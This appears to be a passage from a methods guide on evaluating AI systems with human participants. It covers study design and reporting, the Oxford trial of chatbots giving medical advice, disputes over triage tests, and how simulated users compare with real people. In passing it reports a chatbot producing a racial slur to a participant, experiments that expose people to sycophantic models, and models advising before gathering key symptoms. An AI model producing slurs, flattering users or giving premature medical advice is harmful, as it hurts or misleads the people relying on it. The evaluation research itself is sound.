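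Pay affects who takes part and how they work. METR's lower rate probably made it harder to recruit developers who disliked working without AI. People paid by the hour have little reason to hurry, which is a problem if the study measures speed, while people paid by the task have a reason to rush. A bonus for right answers encourages effort but gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that pay shouldn't be so high that people feel indebted to the researchers or unable to refuse.

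### When to stop the study

The simplest rule is to choose the number of participants in advance and stop when they have finished. An evaluator who checks the results five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at 5% has about a 14% risk of finding a significant difference when none exists. Requiring significance at about 1.6% at each check keeps the overall risk at 5%.

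Researchers may have other good reasons to stop or pause a study. The guidelines suggest tracking how many people leave each group, how many finish suspiciously fast and how much participants use the model, and setting limits beforehand that trigger a review. Uneven departures are especially worrying because if the people who struggle most leave the control group but stay in the AI group, the control group will look better than it should. In the biology trial, 12 people without AI and 13 with it left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted all 25 as not having completed the work.

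An evaluator may also have to stop a study to protect participants. When a HALIE crossword player asked TextBabbage what a young pigeon is called, it replied with a racial slur, even though the software blocked a list of words. Such replies to innocent questions are probably much rarer now. But evaluators also expose people to bad output on purpose, as in the experiments with sycophantic models. They should tell participants beforehand what kinds of output they might see, and explain afterwards what the model was set up to do.

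Filtering the output more strictly protects participants, but it can make a model look safer than it will be in use. If the study needs a filter that the real product lacks, the evaluator should record what the filter blocks.

### Cost, delay and models that change

The essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes testing every new model with people and estimates that this would cost about $10,000 per model. The money would pay engineers to do 50 tasks of about an hour each with the model's help. Using two or three engineers per task would double or triple the cost, and experts in fields such as cybersecurity might cost ten times as much. The cost is low partly because nobody does the tasks without AI. The essay suggests estimating how long the tasks would take without it, but METR's first trial is a reason to distrust such estimates.

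Laboratory studies are slower and harder to repeat. Romero-Severson and colleagues say that planning, ethical review, the experiment and analysis can take weeks to months, so researchers can't run one for every model release. They recommend occasional large studies to find out where AI helps people, followed by cheaper benchmarks based on their findings. That would be a sensible use of the money, although someone would need to check periodically that the benchmarks still predict what people do.

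Models can change during a study. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks of the biology trial, and participants in the AI group could use both. The paper appeared six months after the trial ended. Paskov and colleagues identify nine difficulties, and they class only this one, keeping the treatment the same throughout, as specific to language models. The others have precedents in earlier kinds of trial.

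Adding new models makes sense if evaluators want to know what people can do with the best AI available at the time. If they are comparing two particular models, they should instead fix the exact versions and, if possible, get the supplier to promise not to change them.

Once a supplier withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the study with it. Other researchers can still reanalyze the conversations if the evaluator has kept them, and they can repeat the design with a newer model. They should plan for a smaller effect than the original study found. According to the guidelines, repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people.

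### What to report

No single reporting standard covers all of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting how AI models perform on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its first version doesn't cover studies with people, but it includes some preliminary advice on them and refers evaluators to CONSORT and SPIRIT, the standards for reporting and planning clinical trials.

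Several criteria in McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard are still useful here. Evaluators should name the exact model version, say which safeguards were active, and state in advance what result would change their conclusion. If some details would be dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving them to an independent body and publishing a statement from that body. The standard only assesses reporting, so a badly designed study could still get full marks.

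*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests checking whether a claim goes too far by stating it in one sentence that names the people, the condition, the effect with its margin, the comparison and the period. For the biology trial, that sentence might be: "Among 153 novices in the Boston area, access to models from mid-2025 multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 0.79 (margin 0.24 to 2.62), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." A headline such as "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" leaves out nearly all of these details.

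A report on an interactive evaluation should include at least:

- who took part, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, and how much they knew about the subject and about AI;
- what the comparison group could use, and how much AI people in each group actually used;
- the exact model versions, settings, interface and safeguards, with the date of any change;
- how the evaluator assigned people to conditions, and in what order they met them;
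- the main outcome, planned sample size and stopping rule, with proof that the evaluator chose them before collecting data;
- how many people started, left and were excluded in each group, and why;
- the size of the effect and its margin of error, allowing for several answers from the same person;
- any harm to participants, by group;
- who paid for the study and supplied the models;
- where other researchers can find the instructions, conversations, data and code.

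## Finding where a conversation fails: a trial of chatbots for medical advice

Comparing groups can show that a chatbot doesn't help people, but an evaluator has to examine the conversations to find out why. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Oxford that compared people who used chatbots for medical advice with people who used their usual sources. The researchers then looked for the point in the conversations where the right answers were lost.

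### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home or while out. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details, such as the student's degree course, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

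Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK played the part of these patients in up to two scenarios each. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before replying) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

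Participants answered two questions: which health service they needed, and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. The second answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' lists.

### Naming the illness and choosing what to do

People who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. They named one in fewer than 34.5% of responses, whichever model they used. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that they did so a bit less than half the time.

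The trial found no significant difference in how often people chose the right health service. Across all four groups, people chose correctly 43% of the time and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57/600)). A chatbot could therefore have improved or worsened people's choices by a few points without the trial detecting it.

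In their web summary, Bean and colleagues conclude that people "are better off using online searches or their own judgment", without distinguishing between these two results. That is true for naming conditions, but the trial found no such advantage for deciding what to do, which probably matters more to a patient. Someone with bleeding on the brain who goes to hospital because they suspect meningitis has still gone to the right place.

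### Following the right answer through the conversation

To find out where the chatbots' users went wrong, Bean and colleagues gave each full scenario directly to each model 60 times. They added this test after registering their plan for the trial. They also searched every conversation for the conditions the model had mentioned.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
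|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop averages 26 points. It occurs before the model has mentioned a relevant condition, so users can't have caused it by ignoring good advice. The most likely cause is that users left information out of their messages. But when the models were tested alone, they were also asked directly to name conditions, whereas a user might only ask whether to see a doctor. Some of the drop may come from this difference, and some from models misinterpreting what users told them.

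The second drop, which averages at least 34 points, comes from cases where the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user didn't include one in their answer. It isolates people's failure to use the model's suggestions, but only imperfectly, because a few users may have named a relevant condition from their own knowledge.

These figures can also show how much an improvement at one stage would help. If M is the share of conversations in which the model mentions a relevant condition, and T is the final success rate divided by M, then:

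final success rate = M × T

M averaged 0.686, so T was at most 0.345/0.686, or about 0.50. Suppose a developer fixed the first problem, so that models mentioned a relevant condition in conversation as often as they named one when tested alone. If T stayed the same, users would succeed at most 0.949 × 0.50 = 47% of the time, roughly as often as the control group. To clearly beat ordinary searching, the developer would also have to get more people to take up the right suggestion.

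The most urgent fix may differ between models. Command R+ did worst when tested without users. In conversation, it mentioned a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of this could be chance, but it suggests the developer of Command R+ should look first at how the model presents its suggestions.

In ChatBench, by contrast, when users failed on questions GPT-4o could answer alone, it usually hadn't given them the right answer. More of the loss in the Oxford trial came after the right answer had appeared in the conversation. One likely reason is that ChatBench's users could match the reply against four options, while the trial's participants had to pick out the right condition themselves.

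### Why people didn't take up the right suggestion

The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Users' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

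A list of possibilities doesn't help much if you can't tell which one is right, so it would be unfair to call the participants careless. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one mentioned that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but confidence is a poor guide if the model sounds equally confident about everything.

Some of the errors in choosing a health service came from the models themselves. Working alone, GPT-4o chose correctly in 64.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 48.8% and Command R+ in 55.5%. Users who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong almost half the time. Newer models can do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable recommendation in 88.7% of its responses to respiratory questions, though those were different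 cases.

### Reading 30 transcripts

Counts show where answers are lost but not how, so Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. For each, they recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information to identify the condition, whether the whole conversation did, whether the model's suggestions were accurate, and whether the user followed them.

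In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message was incomplete. One user asked about pain caused by gallstones without saying where it was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of these conversations, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting.

The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a minor phrase in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although everyone in the trial lived in the UK. Users sometimes corrected a model, as when one user reached the correct conclusion after redirecting a model that had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone.

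Two people described symptoms of the same condition, bleeding on the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency room. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the second person's message, which says that the headache came on suddenly, a detail the first person hadn't mentioned.

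Bean and colleagues treat the pair as an example of the model's inconsistency. It could equally be an example of missing information, because sudden onset is an important warning sign of this kind of bleeding. But a doctor who heard about the other symptoms would have asked how the headache began.

Thirty transcripts are enough to discover kinds of failure but not to estimate precisely how often each occurs. The margin of error on 16 out of 30 is about plus or minus 18 percentage points. The count also doesn't show that incomplete openings caused the failures without a comparison between successful and unsuccessful conversations. If half of the successful ones also began with an incomplete message, the cause would have to be something that happened later.

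### Medical exam questions as a predictor

A chatbot's score on medical exam questions may not show which illnesses it handles badly in conversation. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, the model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users named a relevant condition.

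The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some conditions had very few questions (tinnitus had six), and scores that noisy would correlate only weakly with anything. The size of the gap is better evidence that exam results overstate what users will achieve. (Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models, which the next section covers.)

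### Real patients and newer models

The use of written scenarios limits what the trial can show about real illness. A real patient can answer a follow-up question by checking how they feel, while a participant could only look at the scenario. But the scenario also listed symptoms that a real patient might not notice, and participants had no reason to be frightened. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants did.

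The control group used its usual sources, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help at all. A repeat of the trial now would also make a somewhat different comparison, because AI summaries in search results were still uncommon in 2024.

The models tested are also old, and OpenAI has argued that it has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). No trial yet seems to have given 2026 models to members of the public, included a control group and scored the decisions people reached. Two studies with real patients and somewhat newer models come closest.

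Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, asking, for instance, when the symptoms began and what made them worse. A chatbot's answer counted as correct if its top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a clinician. By this measure, the interviewing versions were 28% more accurate on average.

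This is good evidence about the first drop in the Oxford trial, because the versions differed mainly in how they gathered information. If asking more questions improves the suggestions, missing information was probably part of the problem. But only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis, and they may have misremembered or misunderstood it.

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had 100 patients talk to AMIE, a medical system based on Gemini 2.5, before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. This is higher than the 66% to 73% in the Oxford conversations, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and a list counted as correct if the diagnosis appeared anywhere on it. The study had no comparison group.

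Both studies score the chatbot's list, not what patients concluded from it. They suggest that M in the formula above can be much higher than it was in the Oxford trial, but they don't estimate T.

### The dispute over triage tests

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the trial's researchers answers the complaint about old models by pointing to newer studies of triage, or deciding how urgently someone needs care. The most disputed of these, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), reported that OpenAI's health product, ChatGPT Health, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies.

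The researchers tested the product in January 2026 using written cases, without any patients. Their prompt instructed the product to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency room now), even if it would normally ask a question.

The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses about two illnesses, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Of those 33 responses, 28 were about asthma. The study's supplement also covers four classic emergencies, such as stroke and severe allergic reaction, and the product chose D in all 128 responses about them. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate is 33/192, or 17%. The 51.6% is a reason to worry about asthma, but it is not an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

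According to Medical Economics, OpenAI objected that the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University went further and argued that the test's format had caused the failures, a claim they have since revised. In the new version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats.

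| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage on the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The models were least accurate, and under-triaged most often, when the questions and answers were most like ordinary use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues' first experiment had suggested the opposite. On an asthma case written for that experiment, three models chose emergency care in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, and in 100% when they could answer freely. The researchers now say that format can affect the result in either direction.

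Part of the problem comes from reducing a paragraph of advice to one letter. All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage on the four emergency cases got a C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours). For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high. The language models scoring the answers counted only the main recommendation, without its condition. But the models wrote new answers for each format, so the experiment can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

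Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A doctor reviewed 23 answers and rated 20 as safe, which may be right for patients who follow the advice. The second drop in the Oxford trial is a reason to test whether people do, since a plan with several conditions gives them more to follow. Neither side has tested this, so their dispute doesn't settle whether newer models have solved the problems seen in the trial.

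### Whether current models ask before they advise

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, look at the start of the conversation, where many of the Oxford users left out information. They call the distance between a vague complaint and a description a doctor could use the "preformulation gap". Most medical tests of chatbots skip this stage because they start with a clearly described case.

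The researchers wrote four cases in which the patient opens with a message like "leg sore maybe pulled it" and the danger emerges later. The person with the sore leg has a swollen calf after a long journey, which could mean a blood clot. In July 2026, they sent these messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. After they added an instruction to ask questions first, this happened in none of the 12.

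Because a fixed script reveals the important facts whether or not the model asks for them, the researchers also ran two of the cases with a simulated patient who mostly disclosed facts only when asked. In one case, the patient was vomiting and had skipped an insulin injection. Before the script revealed the skipped insulin, the patient's diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The instruction made models ask questions, but did not ensure that they asked about the important facts.

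With four cases and one run per condition, the study can't show how common these failures are. In it, the models usually gave suitably urgent advice once they had the facts. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a larger test that points to the same weakness, asked 11 models what to do at each point in a patient's story. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even though the prompt told the models to be safe and focus on the next action. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases and classified the replies, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

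Newer models may be improving at this. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. In the interviews for *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people valued such questions even when they had to wait several turns for an answer.

### A procedure for locating failures

An evaluator can apply the Oxford method to any task with a checkable answer, with a few additions that deal with its weak points.

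1. Before collecting data, list the facts that each task depends on and the answers that count as correct. For the headache, the facts would include the sudden onset and the stiff neck.
2. Give the model the whole task, with the same question that users have to answer.
3. For each conversation, record which facts the user gave at the start, which they added later and whether the model had asked for them.
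4. Record whether the model gave a correct answer, how many wrong ones it gave alongside it, and what the user finally decided.
5. Assign each failure to the first point at which something went wrong, and count the failures at each point.

The readers should read successful conversations as well as failed ones, and they shouldn't know the outcome when they judge the user's messages. Readers who know that a user failed are more likely to judge the opening message incomplete. Two people should independently code some of the same transcripts to check whether they agree. If a type of failure occurs in 5% of conversations, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.95³⁰), and a sample of 100 has a 99% chance.

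Replaying a conversation can show whether the user or the model caused a failure, which reading alone often can't. The evaluator puts everything the user said into a single message, adds the direct question from step 2 and sends it to the model several times. If the model now answers correctly, the user had given it enough information and something about the conversation caused the failure. If it still fails, the evaluator adds the missing facts one at a time to see which ones change the answer.

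For the two headaches, this would mean sending each message to GPT-4o perhaps 20 times, then adding "suddenly" to the first message and sending it another 20 times. If the advice changes only when the word is added, the missing fact explains the difference. If GPT-4o sometimes recommends a dark room and sometimes the emergency room in reply to the same message, the model is inconsistent.

| First point of failure | What the evaluator sees | What to try |
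|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the task | It fails even with the full task | A better model |
| A key fact is missing | The replay succeeds only after the evaluator adds the fact | Having the model ask for that fact before it advises |
| The model mishandles the conversation | The replay succeeds with only what the user said | Having the model summarize the facts before it answers |
| The right answer is hard to pick out | The reply gives it among several wrong ones | Fewer suggestions, with reasons for preferring one |
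| The user rejects a clear right answer | The final decision contradicts the reply | Asking users why, then changing the explanation |

The last column contains guesses, and a change that fixes one stage can make another worse. A model that asks ten questions may get every fact it needs, but the user may leave before it gives an answer. The evaluator should therefore test each change by randomly assigning people to the old and new versions, as Breda and colleagues did, but score what people decide to do as well as what the chatbot suggests.

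## Replacing participants with simulated users

Testing every change to a chatbot with new participants is slow and expensive. Many evaluators instead use a simulated user, which is a language model prompted or trained to play the person in the conversation. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), each tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and 9 cents with the best simulated user. This saving is useful only if conversations with simulated users lead to the same conclusions as conversations with people.

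### How to build a simulated user

A simulated user needs a goal, some information that the assistant doesn't have, and a rule for ending the conversation. If the assistant already had all the information, it could do the whole task at once without a conversation.

*τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used example that tests customer-service agents that can look up and change records in a database. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, with GPT-4 playing the customer. In one task, GPT-4 gets a hidden instruction to play Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The instruction also includes the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

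The conversation then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the hidden instruction and the conversation so far, and writes the customer's next message. It can't see what the agent looks up.
2. The agent replies or uses the database, following a policy document that the customer doesn't have.
3. This repeats until GPT-4 sends a fixed stop marker.
4. Software checks whether the database is in the one correct final state and whether the agent told the customer both amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. The agent passes only if both are true.

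If an instruction is vague, the simulated customer may make different choices each time, and there is no single correct final state. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each task repeatedly and rewrote the instruction until they found no ambiguity. Even so, when they read 40 failed conversations with the shop's agent, they traced four of them to the customer's instruction.

Because simulated customers are cheap, an evaluator can repeat the same task many times to see how reliable an agent is. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k attempts chosen from them all succeeded is:

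pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the final score is the average over all tasks. A task with 6 successes in 8 attempts has a pass^1 of 6/8 = 75%, but a pass^4 of only 15/70 = 21%. GPT-4o, the best agent Yao and colleagues tested, had a pass^1 of 61% on the shop's tasks and a pass^8 below 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2% (0.61⁸), so the agent must have been fairly reliable on some tasks and poor on others. This would be hard to learn from human participants, because they would remember their earlier attempts when repeating a conversation.

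*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a newer version, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks where the simulated customer can also use tools. These tasks are closer to technical support, in which the caller often has to do part of the work.

### Giving a model the task in pieces

Simulated users are especially useful for experiments that need tight control over what the user says. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) tested whether models do worse when a user reveals the details of a task gradually. They took 600 tasks from existing benchmarks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and split each one into pieces.

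In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he will take to have 60. The simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more detail per message. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has to revise its answer to 60/(20 − 8) = 5 hours.

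GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing the piece of information that best fitted the conversation and rewording it. Each conversation ended when the model being tested gave the right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand and found simulation errors in under 5%.

The study compared three ways of giving 15 models the same information, with ten attempts at each task. It produced over 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000.

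| How the model received the task | Average score, relative to the original wording |
|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 100% |
| All the pieces as a list, in one message | 95% |
| One piece per message | 61% |

The list contained the same reworded pieces as the conversation, so rewording explains little of the 39% drop. Most of the drop came from unreliability. Laban and Hayashi measured a model's best performance on a task as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best performance fell by 16%, while the gap more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to answer too early, make assumptions about missing details, and then rely on their own wrong answers.

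Splitting a task into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Repeating all the earlier details in every message helped only a little, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the task types from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it got the whole task at once.

Laban and Hayashi think that real conversations probably go even worse, because their simulated user never gives up and always reveals everything eventually. That may be right, but the simulated user could only reveal pieces of the task. Unlike a person, it couldn't point out a wrong assumption or start again in a new chat, as they advise real users to do. The experiment is good evidence about how models handle information spread across messages, but it doesn't show how much performance drops with real users.

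The 39% figure is out of date because it comes from older models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models still seem to answer too early. In the July 2026 medical tests described in the previous section, they gave advice before asking about important symptoms.

### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Simulating users is harder when the aim is to predict what people will do. Bean and colleagues tried this by repeating their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told the model that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and not invent symptoms. It consulted each of the three chatbots ten times about each of the ten scenarios, making 300 conversations.

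| | Chatbots alone | Simulated patients | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right health service | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients chose the right service about as often as the chatbots did alone. They may have passed on all the important symptoms and followed the advice, or GPT-4o, playing the patients, may have used its own medical knowledge despite being told that it had none.

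The simulated patients also varied much less than people, so running the same prompt ten times is a poor substitute for recruiting ten people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong one.

A simulation that gets the average wrong could still be useful if it shows which scenarios are hard. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's scores from simulated scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when one scenario's simulated score is 10 points higher than another's, people's scores are also 10 points higher on average. The slopes for the three chatbots were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a service. They were between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming a condition, so the simulation had no predictive value on that task.

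These slopes are rough estimates because each chatbot had only ten scenarios, but even the highest upper limit was only 0.62. The simulation used one prompt and one old model, so better simulated patients may be possible. The ones tested would have given a developer false confidence about the average and little help finding the scenarios where people struggle.

### Training a simulated user on ChatBench

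One way to make simulated users more realistic is to train them on real conversations. Chang and colleagues did this with the conversations they had collected for ChatBench, using GPT-4o as the simulated user. They divided its job into two steps:

1. Given a quiz question, write the first message to the chatbot.
2. Given the question and the conversation so far, either write the next message or, if the conversation has settled the question, submit an answer.

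A real conversation in which the user sent k messages gives k + 1 training examples. If someone sent two messages and then chose B, the first example trains the simulated user to write the opening message, the second to write the follow-up, and the third to stop and submit B. The third kind matters because people sometimes submit wrong answers, and the simulated user has to learn to do so too.

Chang and colleagues randomly chose 60% of the questions (237) for training and kept the other 159 for testing. For each test question, they generated ten new conversations and compared the share of correct answers with the share among real users. They included only questions that at least five people had answered with the same chatbot, which left 132 for GPT-4o and 124 for Llama-3.1-8b.

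| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Correlation, users of GPT-4o | Correlation, users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Model-alone score, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted worse than the model-alone score, which requires no simulation. It made too few human mistakes and got far too many questions right every time. Training helped a lot, but for Llama-3.1-8b the trained simulator's lead over the model-alone score is small and could be due to chance. Evaluators should always compare a simulated user with a simpler method, because improving the simulator doesn't show that it is better than that method.

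The split also limits what the test can show, because Chang and colleagues held back questions but not people, subjects or chatbots. Most participants probably contributed conversations to both the training and test sets, and the simulated user was trained on people's responses to the same two chatbots used in the test. It might do worse with a chatbot that asks many more questions than those two do.

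### Replacing τ-bench's customers with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the largest direct comparison so far between simulated users and people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people in the US play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent in the main comparison was always GPT-5.2.

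The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people playing the customer. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8%. That figure is the highest from many simulated users, so the typical inflation is smaller, but a 14-point gap is too large to be chance.

This may be because simulated customers generally volunteered more information than people did, were more polite and were less likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. When asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, one person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three. An agent tested only with simulated customers is rarely tested on vague or irritated ones.

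To measure such differences, Zhou and colleagues compared how often a behaviour occurred among simulated users (M) and among people (H):

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H)

In one comparison, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a similarity of 100 × 2 × 1/(1 + 29), or about 7 out of 100. The overall index is the average of six scores. Four combine many such comparisons of behaviour, one measures how closely the agent's success rates with simulated users matched those with people, and one measures how closely their ratings of the agent matched. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7 on this index, while the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

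A simulated user can score low on the index and still give about the right success rate. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculated the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 61.9 on the index, but its gap was 8.6 percentage points, about the same as the gap between groups of people (8.1). GPT-5.1 scored higher on the index, at 73.5, but had a gap of 17.2 points. Sounding like a customer and giving the right success rate are partly separate skills, so an evaluator who only needs the success rate shouldn't choose a simulated user by the overall index.

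Telling a simulated user to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it now sounded uncertain about twice as often as people did. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Automatic scores and people's ratings

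Zhou and colleagues also asked each participant whether the agent had completed the task, and compared the answers with τ-bench's automatic score. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations automatically scored as failures, and in no more than 67% of those scored as passes. The automatic score was therefore almost no guide to whether participants thought the task was done. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

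The automatic score may still have been right in some of these cases. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice when the agent changes the wrong order. The agent also sometimes has to refuse a request because of the shop's policy, and 81% of the conversations that people described as refusals of this kind passed. A customer may then reasonably say that their task wasn't completed, even though the agent did its job.

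In other cases the automatic score is probably too strict. It accepts only one final state, but a person playing a customer may accept a different lamp from the one the task's writer intended. τ-bench also has known faults in its tasks and scoring. An evaluator should read a sample of the disagreements before deciding which measure to trust.

Using a language model to fill in the customer's survey didn't work well either. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% for how human-like the agent was.

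### Evidence that simulated users can replace people

Dou and colleagues are more optimistic. They had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine models, either to get help with a mathematics problem or to write a document. The participants rated the models from 1 to 10. GPT-4o wrote a profile of the user from each conversation, covering features such as message length and how the user gave feedback. It then played each user in a new conversation with the same model, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the result.

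The profiles made the simulated users more realistic. In tutoring, people's messages averaged 16 words, while simulated users' messages averaged 90 words without a profile and 24 with one.

To compare the ratings, Dou and colleagues grouped the conversations by model and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 averages for each task. The rank correlation between simulated and human averages rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. They conclude that simulated users with profiles are a practical alternative to human evaluation, at less than 3% of the cost.

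These correlations are encouraging, but they come from a fairly easy test. Each profile describes how a person behaved in the same conversation the simulated user is meant to reproduce. A developer testing a new tutor wouldn't have profiles of how people behave with it. Dou and colleagues also tested 18 models with a fixed set of existing profiles, but they had no new human ratings to check the results against.

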